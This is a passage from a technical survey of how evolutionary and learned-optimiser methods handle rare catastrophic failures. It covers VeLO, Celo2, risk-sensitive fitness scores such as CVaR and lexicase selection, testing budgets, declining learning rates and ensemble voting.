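where the shift is a fraction of the ranking's length.

When the spread of the robots' starting joint angles was 0.1 radians, the ratio was 25% for the one-legged hopper and 3% for the humanoid. In the humanoid's population of 500, individuals moved about 161 places in rank between evaluations, compared with about 166 if the rankings were random. The humanoids failed to learn to walk at this spread, but they walked in most runs when it was 0.03 radians.

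More evaluations per individual should make the ranking more reliable. Carvalho and Nolfi tried up to ten and extended the runs so that the extra evaluations did not reduce the number of generations. Performance improved for the hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid, did not change significantly for the cheetah-like runner, and got worse for the two-legged walker.

They suggest that repeated evaluation may favour "mediocre but reliable strategies" that avoid very low scores but never achieve very high ones. A designer might want such a strategy for a robot whose failures are expensive. The final tests used only ten episodes per robot, too few to reveal rare failures, so they don't show whether the strategies were more reliable.

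Variation can also help evolution escape a poor solution. One reward function gave robots points for staying upright, and many evolved to stand still, scoring about 1,000. Large random disturbances to their movements made this less common. Robots that evolved with large disturbances often performed better even when tested with small ones. The robots tolerated disturbances at every step much better than variation in their starting posture, probably because they could correct for the disturbances as they moved.

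### Learned optimisers outside their training range

The most extensive tests on longer and larger tasks have used learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that replace an update rule such as Adam. A learned optimiser receives the gradients of the network being trained and returns the changes to that network's weights. The optimiser's own parameters correspond to the genotype, and researchers call the outer loop that sets them meta-training.

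Many of these systems use evolution strategies for meta-training. In the basic version, the algorithm adds random noise ε to the optimiser's parameters φ, subtracts the same noise from a second copy, and lets each copy train a network. After P such pairs, it estimates the slope of the average loss L as

g = 1/(2σ²P) × Σ ε × [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)]

where σ is the size of the noise, and moves φ in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlike truncation selection, this calculation takes the size of a failure into account. That is not always an advantage, since one diverging run can produce such a large difference in loss that it drowns out the others.

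In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used evolution strategies to train an optimiser on a very large scale, with about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's specialised chip for machine learning). To prevent tasks with large losses from dominating, they scaled each task's gradient to the same length before averaging. A complete failure on one task therefore influenced the optimiser no more than a slightly poor result on another.

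On 83 test tasks similar to those in meta-training, VeLO trained networks faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate every time, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. Its failures came outside that range:

- Its performance lagged behind standard optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Few of its training tasks had even 5% of that number. Training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters.
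- Meta-training covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On one scientific task, VeLO did far better than the tuned alternative up to about 150,000 steps, but beyond 200,000 its results became worse even in absolute terms.
- It struggled to continue training a network that was already partly trained, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights.
- In one test on reinforcement learning, which was not part of meta-training, a simulated ant learned only to stand still.

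*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, found further weaknesses when it compared VeLO with five standard optimisers on four larger tasks. VeLO requires the number of training steps to be set in advance, and this setting was critical. With the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target on one task but missed it on another. With 75% of that number, it missed the first target and reached the second. It was not consistently better than the standard optimisers at their default settings, although it scored well on how quickly it reached targets on held-out data. Many of its loss values were close to the best ones, so missing a target was usually not a catastrophic failure.

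Later optimisers handled longer runs better. *Celo* (2025) describes one that trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps and scored 1.85 on runs of 10,000 steps, compared with 0.34 for a version of VeLO. However, these scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so the risky learner's score would be 0.5% even if it failed on a quarter of all tasks.

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) went much further outside the training range. They meta-trained their optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on four classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. It remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the training tasks. It was also stable over 50,000 steps on a large image task, 25 times the longest run in meta-training.

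Much of this improvement came from limiting what evolution controls. The optimiser scales each update to a standard size, and the user chooses the step size. Evolution therefore sets mainly the direction of each update, which seems to transfer better than its size. Randomly rescaling the weights of the training networks, which made them more varied, also helped. Without it, the loss on a small language model was 4.417 instead of 3.812.

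The choice of step size can cause failure. Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven values and reported the best result. At the highest value, the optimiser did worse on a language model and became unstable in reinforcement learning. The reported results therefore show how well the optimiser works after tuning, and a user who cannot try several values might get worse results.

In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) changed the training tasks instead. Meta-training that starts every run from random weights spends much of its time on early steps that the optimiser already handles well, and too little on later ones, where errors have had time to accumulate. Their method, ELO, saves the network at the point of lowest loss in a run, after which progress stops or the run diverges. About 80% of new runs start from one of these saved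 states.

On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimiser kept encountering situations it could not handle. Huang and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate a standard optimiser at first and gradually reduced the imitation. Together, the two techniques raised one image model's accuracy with a simple learned optimiser from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. On another image model, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.1%, still below AdamW's 75.8%.

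ELO applied to Celo2 gave lower losses than Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

These results show clear progress in typical performance but give little information about rare failures. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers repeat them only a few times. Huang and colleagues, for example, used three random seeds for each image model. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

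### Searching for failures before deployment

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. Adversarial task search is meant to find them faster by looking for tasks on which the learner does badly. The designer describes each task with a set of numbers, such as the position and size of a circle, and a search algorithm adjusts those numbers to increase the learner's error.

A search for the highest error can get stuck on impossible tasks. Suppose it finds a task with ten classes and random labels, where every learner gets about 90% of the answers wrong. No change to the learner would help, but the task would look like its greatest weakness because the error is so high.

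Regret avoids this problem. It is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's own score. If the better of the two example learners sets the standard on solvable tasks, their regrets in percentage points are:

| Task | Steady learner's error | Risky learner's error | Steady learner's regret | Risky learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0 |
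| Task that defeats the risky learner | 2% | 60% | 0 | 58 |
| Random labels | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The two learners have the same worst-case error, 90%, so worst-case fitness on these tasks could not separate them. The steady learner's greatest regret is 1.5 and the risky learner's is 58, which clearly favours the steady learner. Greatest regret ignores how common each task is, so a change in task frequencies cannot reverse this result. The drawback is that it would favour the steady learner even if the risky one failed only once in a billion tasks.

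An evolved curriculum uses the same measure during training:

1. Generate random tasks and estimate the learner's regret on each.
2. Store the tasks with the highest regret.
3. Train the learner on the stored tasks.
4. Make small random changes to these tasks, estimate the regret on the new versions, and store those on which it is high.
5. Remove tasks that the learner has mastered, and repeat.

The tasks tend to become harder as the learner improves, but impossible tasks drop out because their regret is zero. ELO's store of difficult states has a similar purpose but does not use regret. It saves the point where progress stops, whether the optimiser has failed or the network cannot improve further.

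Nobody knows the best achievable score on most tasks. Designers can estimate it from a second learner or from the best of several attempts. If the second learner fails on the same task, the estimated regret is close to zero, so the search discards a real failure as an impossible task. For evolved learners, every estimate also requires at least one complete lifetime of training, which took tens of thousands of samples in Bullinaria's simulations.

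Making small changes to a task helps an adversarial search find a failure if nearby tasks are already somewhat difficult for the learner. If those tasks are no harder than others, the search does little better than random testing. To find failures like those in Bullinaria's networks, it would also have to vary the starting weights.

Searching for tasks on which a learner fails does not measure how often it will fail in use. A learner that fails on half the tasks in a search could still have a failure rate of one in a million in use, because the tasks in the search were chosen for their difficulty. Estimating the real rate requires a separate random sample or knowledge of how common such tasks will be.

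A search cannot test a learner on tasks that its generator cannot produce or that need too much compute to run. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged because activations kept growing. They traced this to the size of the experiment, which was much larger than the tasks in meta-training. A search limited to small, short tasks would probably have missed this failure.

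## Putting bad outcomes into the fitness score

Knowing which tasks defeat a learner doesn't help evolution unless those failures lower the learner's fitness enough to matter. Risk-sensitive selection uses a score that counts spread or bad outcomes as well as the mean. The choice of score can decide which learner wins, as the steady and risky learners show when the risky one fails on 1% of tasks:

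| Score, in error rates (lower is better) | Steady learner | Risky learner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.095 | Risky |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2 | 7.0 | Steady |
| Mean of the squared error rate | 4 | 36.2 | Steady |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 0.5 | Risky |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2 | 12.4 | Steady |
| Worst case | 2 | 60 | Steady |

### Subtracting the standard deviation

A common risk-sensitive score is

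score = μ − κσ

where μ is a candidate's mean fitness, σ is its standard deviation, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm trains each candidate on several tasks, with new starting weights each time, and calculates μ and σ from the results. For error rates, where lower is better, the score becomes μ + κσ. The risky learner then scores 1.095 + 5.92κ, which is worse than the steady learner's 2 once κ exceeds about 0.15.

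Truncation selection favours spread, so the penalty has to outweigh that advantage before selection acts against spread. If scores are roughly normal, the top 10% reproduce and each score is an average over 16 tasks, this requires κ to exceed 1.28/√16, or 0.32.

One objection to using the standard deviation is that it also penalizes unusually good results. Suppose a learner has a 2% error rate on nine tasks out of ten and makes no errors on the tenth. It is never worse than the steady learner and sometimes better. But its mean is 1.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so with κ = 1 it scores 2.4, which is worse than the steady learner's 2. A semideviation avoids this by counting only the results that are worse than the mean. This learner's semideviation is 0.19, so its score becomes 1.99, slightly better than the steady learner's. The risky learner is still heavily penalized, because its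 semideviation is about 5.9.

The penalty also works only if some candidates' scores vary more than others'. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) points out that if all the noise comes from a sensor that measures fitness, every candidate has the same variance and selection cannot reduce it.

### Transforming scores before averaging

A designer can also apply a curve to each result before averaging:

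score = E[u(f)]

Here f is the fitness on one task and u is a concave function, which rises more slowly as f increases. A loss at low fitness therefore outweighs an equal gain at high fitness. The negative of the squared error rate has this effect. It gives the risky learner a score of −36.2 and the steady learner a score of −4.

The fitness score has to curve enough for the steady learner to win. The logarithm of the percentage of correct answers is concave, but the risky learner still wins under that score because its geometric mean is higher. If the score is the error rate raised to a power, the steady learner wins only when the power is above about 1.3.

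The transformation has no effect if each individual does a single task and selection depends on rank, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Truncation and tournament selection therefore need to average several transformed results for each individual. Proportional selection responds even to single results because, as Goschin and colleagues note, it maximises the mean of the transformed score, but the response can be slow. Proportional selection cannot use negative scores, so the designer might use 10,000 minus the squared error rate. The steady learner's mean would then be 9,996 and the risky learner's about 9,964, and the steady learner would take about 1,400 generations to grow from half the population to 99%.

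*Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) calls a fitness function risk averse if a random payoff yields lower expected fitness than receiving its average for certain. The exponential function common in models of social evolution rewards risk instead, though it is convenient because adding the same payoff to every individual leaves their relative fitness unchanged. With a logarithmic function, the same addition weakens the penalty for a bad outcome. A fall from 99.5 to 40 lowers the logarithm by 0.91, but by only 0.35 if every learner gets 100 extra points.

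If the designer knows how much harm each outcome would do, the natural choice is a penalty curve that matches that harm. Otherwise the strength of the penalty depends on a fairly arbitrary formula.

### Low quantiles and the worst share of cases

To select on a low quantile of fitness, the algorithm sorts a candidate's results and takes the one at a chosen position, such as the fifth worst out of 100. At p = 1%, the risky learner almost never fails five or more times in 100, so its failures have almost no effect on selection at the 5% quantile.

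CVaR accounts for the size of these failures. *CVaR-RMD* (Cui and Niu, 2026) calculates it from a sample by sorting the losses and averaging a set share of the worst ones. With 64 results and a share of 10%, the average should cover 6.4 results, so the six worst losses count in full, the seventh is weighted by 0.4, and the total is divided by 6.4.

For the risky learner, the CVaR over a worst share α of cases is

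0.5 + 59.5 × p/α

as long as α is at least p. At p = 1% and α = 5%, this is 12.4%. The steady learner wins for any α below about 40%, so the exact choice of tail hardly matters in this comparison.

The choice of share matters more in early generations, when most learners are poor. If a learner fails on 5% of tasks or more, failures fill its entire worst 5%, and its CVaR is 60%. Selection would therefore not reward it for reducing its failure rate from 50% to 10%. Cui and Niu use the mean to break ties, which would help here. A designer could also begin with a larger share and reduce it during evolution.

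Cui and Niu's experiment is evolutionary, but it evolves fixed programs instead of learners. The programs solve three planning problems: packing items into bins, routing delivery vehicles and scheduling jobs on machines. A language model, GPT-4o, mutates them. Each generation has 24 programs, eight of which can be parents, and produces 16 new ones. A run lasts 40 generations, and Cui and Niu repeated it with 15 random seeds. They compared six ways of ranking the programs with the same budget:

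| Ranking score | Mean loss | CVaR, worst 10% | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.47 | 10.03 | 2.3% |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 6.44 | 9.70 | 1.7% |
| 90% quantile | 6.49 | 9.71 | 1.6% |
| Extra tests on hard cases | 6.46 | 9.66 | 1.5% |
| Worst case | 6.61 | 9.62 | 1.3% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6.45 | 9.50 | 1.4% |

A failure here means a program crashed, ran out of time or produced an invalid plan. All five alternatives to the mean lowered the failure rate, and the differences among them were smaller than the gap between them and the mean. The quantile probably did better than in the two-learner example because these losses vary more smoothly.

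CVaR also helped on problems larger than those used in evolution, lowering the failure rate from 3.5% to 2.0%. On public test problems, it reduced the worst-10% average by 6% to 9%.

During evolution a failed run counts as a loss of 25, but the average maximum losses in the tests are only about 14 to 16. The reported losses therefore seem to leave out failed runs, which makes the separate failure rate the better measure of catastrophic failures. Programs ranked by the mean have a mean loss of 6.47 in this comparison, but the separate results for the three problems average 6.57, so small differences in mean loss are not reliable.

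### The worst case over a fixed task set

A worst-case score is a candidate's highest error on any task in a fixed set shared by all candidates. One catastrophic failure is enough to rank the risky learner below the steady one. Of Cui and Niu's programs, those selected with this score had the lowest failure rate but also the highest mean loss.

Scoring learners by their worst result may penalize them for noise or an impossible task. If the steady learner's error rate is normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its worst result will average about 3.3% over 100 tests and 3.6% over 1,000. Extra tests make the same learner look worse, so worst-case scores are comparable only if every candidate takes the same number of tests. Impossible tasks, like the earlier one with random labels, can also occur in practice. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik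 and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments in which some deaths are unavoidable.

A milder version takes the worst of a few random results and averages it over many such groups. With three tasks per group, the risky learner's expected worst error is 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 60, or about 2.3%. This is higher than the steady learner's 2%, so proportional selection on this score should favour the steady learner. Truncation would still favour the risky learner if each candidate did only three tasks, because 97% of its groups would contain no failure.

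Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, took a minimum of this kind across agents. Four simulated agents collected food, and each group's fitness was the amount collected by its least successful member. In one version, all four were copies of the same agent. Schossau and colleagues tested this score with a genetic algorithm and reinforcement learning, and report that it led to fairer and more efficient groups. The result shows that a worst-case score need not lower overall performance, but the minimum was taken over members of a group rather than over one learner's results on different tasks.

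### Training learners on their hardest tasks

Greenberg and colleagues applied CVaR to systems that do learn each new task. Their method uses gradients instead of evolution to train an agent's network so that the agent adapts quickly to tasks such as running with a different body weight.

Their score averages an agent's results within each task before taking the CVaR over tasks, so it can miss the risky learner's failures. If the learner always fails on the same 1% of tasks, its average error on the worst 5% of tasks is 12.4%. But if it fails from 1% of starting weights on every task, every task has the same average error, 1.095%, so the worst-5% average is also 1.095% and the score favours the risky learner. To penalise both kinds of failure, the score has to take the CVaR over individual training runs.

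The simplest version of Greenberg and colleagues' training method runs the agent on a batch of tasks and updates the network using only the tasks with the worst results. If it uses the worst 5%, it discards 95% of the data, and the variance of the updates is 20 times as large. This version failed to learn in all the experiments with a simulated running cheetah. When the cheetah's weight varied, this version's return on the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD, the ordinary method it modified. Much longer training didn't help, so a shortage of data was not the whole problem. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the small number of tasks used for each update may also have contributed.

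Their main method, RoML, makes hard tasks more common instead of throwing easy ones away:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from an adjustable distribution.
2. Train the agent on the whole batch.
3. Find the tasks on which it did worst.
4. Adjust the distribution so that similar tasks become more common, with weights that correct for the earlier adjustments.
5. Repeat with the new distribution.

RoML improved the return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments with simulated robots, each repeated with 30 seeds. For the cheetah with varying weight, it raised VariBAD's return on those tasks from 1,072 to 1,259. Some of the other gains were too small to mean much, such as a rise from 1,140 to 1,141 with a standard deviation of about 30. The mean return over all tasks improved in only five experiments.

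In another experiment, an agent could reach its goal by a short route across a slippery bridge or by a longer, safer one. Agents given ordinary training tried the bridge and occasionally fell, while those trained with CVaR on the worst 1% of tasks took the longer route.

RoML requires control over the training tasks and a formula for their distribution. If the formula allows only one peak, the method cannot concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks. RoML would also work poorly on failures like those in Bullinaria's networks, which were scattered across tasks with no obvious pattern.

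### Keeping performance and stability separate

An algorithm can treat the mean and the spread as separate objectives instead of combining them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The undominated candidates form the Pareto front. Both example learners are on it, because the risky one has the better mean and the steady one has the smaller standard deviation. The designer still has to choose between them, but can see the available trade-offs first.

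Standard deviation is a poor objective on its own. A learner with a 90% error rate on every task has a standard deviation of zero. If the steady learner's error varied even slightly, the useless learner would have the lower standard deviation and would stay on the Pareto front. Using CVaR or the failure rate as the second objective would remove it from the front.

*Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) presents MetaPG, a method that evolves the loss functions of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are the formulas that an agent's networks minimise during training. MetaPG scores each algorithm separately on two objectives, performance on the training task and generalisability to changed versions of it. Stability is part of both scores rather than a third objective. Each score is the mean over random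 seeds minus one standard deviation, which lowers both scores for unstable algorithms.

In one experiment, agents learned to balance a pole one metre long on a moving cart and then faced poles from 0.1 to 3 metres long without further training. Evolution started with 1,000 copies of SAC, a widely used algorithm, and tested each new algorithm with ten seeds. Garau-Luis and colleagues then tested the results with ten new seeds:

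| Algorithm | Performance score | Generalisability score | Spread in performance (SAC = 1) | Spread in generalisability (SAC = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAC | 0.836 | 0.460 | 1 | 1 |
| SAC tuned for performance | 0.864 | 0.312 | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| SAC tuned for generalisability | 0.833 | 0.478 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| Best evolved performer | 0.868 | 0.459 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Evolved compromise | 0.852 | 0.514 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
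| Best evolved generaliser | 0.756 | 0.551 | 1.55 | 0.70 |

The evolved compromise was better and more stable than the original SAC on both scores. The best generaliser was less stable than SAC on the training task. Careful tuning alone nearly matched the best evolved performer and gave the smallest spread in performance, but the tuned algorithm generalised badly.

Most of the improvement came from higher means. The best performer's score rose by 0.032, of which the smaller standard deviation contributed only 0.006. The main results do not include runs without the penalty, so they don't show how much of the stability the penalty caused.

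MetaPG's scores would also miss many rare failures. An algorithm whose training fails for 1% of seeds has a 90% chance of passing on all ten seeds. If an algorithm's agents always fail with one pole length, the generalisability score averages that failure with about 30 other results before calculating the standard deviation, so the failure lowers the mean slightly and adds nothing to the standard deviation.

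Quality-diversity search, another evolutionary method, involves a similar trade-off. It divides behaviour into cells, such as the places where a walking robot can end up, and keeps the best controller in each. In *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) looked for controllers that were both fit and reproducible. In their experiments, a controller is reproducible if the robot's behaviour varies little between attempts, for example if it ends up in nearly the same place, regardless of how much its fitness varies. The controllers don't learn during their lives.

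The designer first states that a gain of δ_r in reproducibility is worth a loss of δ_f in fitness. A new controller then replaces an existing one in its cell in any of these cases:

- Its fitness is higher by at least δ_f.
- It is at least as good in both respects.
- Its fitness is lower by no more than δ_f, and its reproducibility is higher by at least δ_r.

If the same rule used mean error and standard deviation, the steady learner would replace the risky one at δ_f = 1 and δ_r = 5, because its mean error is only 0.905 points higher and its standard deviation is 5.92 lower. The risky learner could not then replace the steady one, because its mean error is less than one point lower. At δ_f = 0.5, the risky learner would replace the steady one.

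Flageat and colleagues compared this rule with a weighted sum and with a version that keeps a Pareto front in every cell. On a two-legged walker, all three produced better collections of controllers than earlier methods (p < 0.005). The evidence was weaker on a six-legged robot.

Demanding reliability too early can keep evolution from finding good solutions. With a four-legged robot, methods that tested every candidate 32 times got stuck with a few poor solutions. Flageat and colleagues suggest that reliable walkers were rare and that evolution could reach them only through brittle ones, which thorough testing eliminated. In a simpler artificial task with the same kind of trap, a rule that accepted a candidate only if it improved both fitness and reproducibility also got stuck.

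### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, does not combine results into a score at all. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes how it chooses a parent:

1. Put the whole population into a pool.
2. Shuffle the test tasks.
3. Take the next task and remove every individual that fails it.
4. Continue until one individual remains, and make it the parent.
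5. If the tasks run out first, choose at random from the remaining individuals.

The algorithm reshuffles the tasks for the next parent. Every task therefore has a chance to come early, when many individuals are still in the pool, and a strong average cannot make up for failing it.

For error rates, the result depends on what counts as failing. If only the individuals with the lowest error on a task survive it, an ordinary task removes all the steady learners, because their error is 2% and the risky learners' is 0.5%. The risky learners would then supply at least 99% of parents. If failing means an error rate above 30%, ordinary tasks remove nobody, and only catastrophic failures count. Variants called ε-lexicase also keep individuals whose error is within a margin of the lowest, which would have to be at least 1.5 percentage points to keep the steady learners.

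This example uses the 30% threshold, equal numbers of risky and steady learners, and 100 tasks that every learner attempts. If the risky learners' failures depend on their starting weights, 37% of the risky learners pass every task, and the steady learners supply about 73% of parents. If the failures depend on the task, all the risky learners fail on the same tasks. There is a 63% chance that the set includes at least one of those tasks, in which case the steady learners supply every parent.

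Lexicase selection can also preserve specialists that succeed on a hard task but do badly elsewhere, which is useful for finding new solutions. *SEPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, chooses parents with lexicase selection 80% of the time and at random otherwise, so that it keeps prompts that solve rare examples. But such a specialist could be a very unreliable learner, so the designer should choose the final system by a different criterion.

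### The number of tests needed to find a rare failure

If the risky learner passes every task in its sample, it beats the steady learner on every score in this section, not just the mean, because no formula can correct for failures that the tests have not found.

The chance of finding at least one failure in n independent tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance at p = 1%, n has to be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99, or 299 tasks. For rarer failures, the number is roughly 3/p:

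| Tasks per candidate | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | almost 100% | 95% |

With some scores, one observed failure is enough to change the choice to the steady learner. If the risky learner fails once in 299 tasks, its estimated worst-5% average is about 4.5%, well above the steady learner's 2%. With a standard-deviation penalty, κ would have to be above 0.38 to reverse the choice, instead of 0.15, because the sample contains fewer failures than expected. The risky learner would still have the better mean unless it failed eight times.

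Measuring the failure rate accurately requires testing on far more tasks. If the failure rate p is 1%, the designer needs 9,900 tasks to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that rate.

Testing each member of a population of 200 on 299 tasks would take 59,800 complete training runs per generation, compared with 200 if each individual does one task. In quality-diversity search, repeated testing reduces the number of new candidates. With 16,384 evaluations per generation, testing every candidate 32 times allows only 512 candidates.

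### Retesting only the leading candidates

An algorithm can avoid most of these tests by giving every candidate a short trial and retesting only the best performers. If 200 candidates do ten tasks each and the best 20 then do 299 more, that takes 7,980 training runs, 13% of the number needed to test all 200 fully.

However, the short trial can eliminate the learners that the longer one is meant to find. Suppose half of the 200 candidates are risky. About 90 of these will get through ten tasks without a failure, and their error rate of 0.5% will rank them above every steady learner. The top 20 will then all be risky, and the longer trial can only choose among them.

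Using the short trial only to remove clearly bad candidates would avoid this. If the limit is an average error of 5%, all 100 steady learners and about 90 risky ones pass, and a random 20 of those that pass would include about ten steady learners. MetaPG similarly requires each new algorithm to meet a threshold on a simple task before it moves on to tasks that need more computation.

Stopping a test at the first catastrophic failure reduces testing further. A learner that fails on 1% of tasks would do about 95 tasks on average instead of 299, and one that fails on 10% would do about ten. Only candidates without a failure need all 299 tasks. This works if the designer wants to reject any candidate that fails, but it does not give an unbiased estimate of the mean or CVaR.

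Cui and Niu spread the tests over generations. Each program faces another 64 cases per generation, and the algorithm keeps its earlier results, so a program that survives five generations has 320. Without the accumulated results, ranking by CVaR led to a failure rate of 2.7%, worse than the 2.3% from ranking by the mean with them. A worst-10% average over 64 cases depends on only about six of them, so it is very noisy.

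Quality-diversity search can retest its stored controllers once per generation and test each new one only once. With 2,048 cells, retesting uses 2,048 of the 16,384 evaluations and leaves 14,336 for new candidates, 28 times as many candidates as if each were tested 32 times. These methods worked better on the four-legged robot because brittle candidates could survive long enough to lead to better ones. On simpler tasks, they were less accurate and did not settle exactly on the trade-off the designer had asked for.

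Even with careful retesting, some candidates will be selected by luck. If 100 candidates each have a 1% chance of failing any given task, about five will complete 299 tasks without a failure, and selection will favour those five. The final choice therefore needs testing on tasks and starting weights that played no part in selection, as in MetaPG's second round of testing.

The final check can be very large if each test takes little compute. *A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints* (2026) searches for designs that must meet all their requirements with a stated probability, so the failure rate is a condition for acceptance rather than part of the score. The final check used 300,000 samples for each design and showed that, in one of three test problems, four runs had produced designs that narrowly missed the required probability. For a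 learner, each sample would be a complete training run.

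## Declining learning rates and voting ensembles

A designer can also reduce rare failures without changing the selection rule or running hundreds of tests per candidate. Bullinaria tried two such remedies on his evolved networks, letting the learning rates fall as a network aged and having several networks vote on each answer.

### A learning rate that falls with age

Many human abilities have critical periods, when people learn quickly, followed by years in which they learn more slowly. Bullinaria, in *Evolving Variable Plasticity in Neural Systems*, described simulations in which a similar decline seemed to benefit artificial networks, even apart from any physical cost of staying able to learn. He later gave each network a scale factor that multiplies all four of its learning rates:

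s(t) = b + (1 − b) × exp(−t/T)

Here t is the network's age in simulated years. At birth s is 1, so the network starts at its full inherited rates. The factor then falls towards the baseline b with time constant T, completing 63% of the fall after T years. Both b and T evolved along with the other ten settings. In earlier work, Bullinaria evolved the whole curve using 40 parameters, and the result was close to this formula.

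An example with one weight shows why a falling learning rate can prevent failures. Suppose the learner's error is ½ × c × d², where d is the weight's distance from its best value and c depends on the task. Each step of gradient descent multiplies d by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, the distance halves at every step on an ordinary task with c = 1. On a rare task with c = 5, each step multiplies d by −1.5, so the weight overshoots its best value and lands further away each time.

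If η later falls to 0.05, the multiplier on the rare task becomes 0.75 and the weight converges. Performance on the ordinary task hardly suffers, because the learner has already mastered it. A genotype can then produce fast early learning without most of the risk, so selection for speed need not also favour overshooting.

### What evolution did with the schedule

The learning rates fell by a factor of about ten under all four selection schemes, but at very different speeds. Bullinaria found time constants of around 20 years for G1, 7 for G1+G1, and 2 for G1+G2 and the steady-state scheme. If b is 0.1, these give the following shares of the initial rate:

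| Age in simulated years | G1 (T = 20) | G1+G1 (T = 7) | G1+G2 and steady state (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 78% | 43% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 11% |
| 20 | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| 60 | 14% | 10% | 10% |

Very large errors became much rarer under every scheme. The plot of error counts above 30 goes up to only 0.09%, a tenth of the range needed for fixed rates.

The effect on learning speed depended on what each scheme rewarded. Because G1 does not penalize a slow start, its networks learned much more slowly at first but ended with far fewer errors. G1+G1 networks also started more slowly and had lower, steadier errors in their later years. The steady-state and G1+G2 networks learned faster than before, but they had the most cases of small errors that persisted past age 50. This is probably because their learning rates were already close to the baseline by age 10, so a network that still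 had something to learn could make only small corrections.

A low rate late in life would also be a handicap if the task changed. In the earlier example of food that turns poisonous, the agent with a learning rate of 0.1 adjusted after 28 pieces of food. At a rate of 0.01 it would need 293. Bullinaria's networks kept the same circle for life, so his results do not reflect this handicap.

### Majority voting and shared failures

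An ensemble combines the outputs of several learners, usually by a vote. Suppose three learners each fail on a fraction p of tasks, independently of one another. The majority fails if exactly two of them fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The total is

3p² − 2p³

If each of three members independently has a p = 1% chance of failing on a task, at least two fail on about 0.03% of tasks, or one in roughly 3,400. One failed member does little harm. If its error rate is 60%, the other two have error rates of 0.5%, and all three make mistakes independently, the majority vote is wrong on 0.6% of points.

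The benefit depends heavily on independence. Suppose each member still fails on 1% of tasks, but some of those tasks defeat every member at once:

| Members | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

Even if only a tenth of the failures are shared, three members fail together four times as often as the formula predicts, and adding more members barely helps.

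Voting can even be worse than using one learner. If failures always occur in exactly two of the three members, and each pair fails together on 0.5% of tasks, every member fails on 1% but the majority fails on 1.5%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority's error rate is never more than twice the average member's, because at least half of the votes must be wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

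### Three trainings or three individuals

Bullinaria formed his ensembles of three in two ways. In one, he trained the same individual three times from different starting weights. This cut mean errors by a factor of three or four but did not eliminate very large errors. In the other, he combined three individuals from the same population, which was much better at removing the large errors.

The difference suggests that failures depend partly on how well an individual's inherited settings suit the task. If unlucky starting weights were the only cause, a vote among three trainings of one individual should have worked as well as a vote among three individuals. Suppose instead that an individual has trouble with 2% of tasks and fails on those half the time, for an overall failure rate of 1%. On those tasks, the majority of three trainings also fails half the time, so voting leaves the overall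 rate at 1%. If which tasks give one individual trouble is independent of which give the others trouble, a vote among three individuals would fail only about 0.03% of the time.

More trainings of the same individual would help only if it usually succeeds on its difficult tasks. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Enough trainings could therefore overcome a 40% failure rate on difficult tasks, but if the rate were 60%, extra trainings would make failure more likely.

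It is a little surprising that three individuals did so much better, since members of an evolved population are close relatives. Recent mutations may partly explain the difference. A harmful mutation in one individual affects all three of its own trainings, but two relatives without the mutation can outvote that individual. Bullinaria did not report which individuals produced the remaining large errors.

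### Larger ensembles and both remedies together

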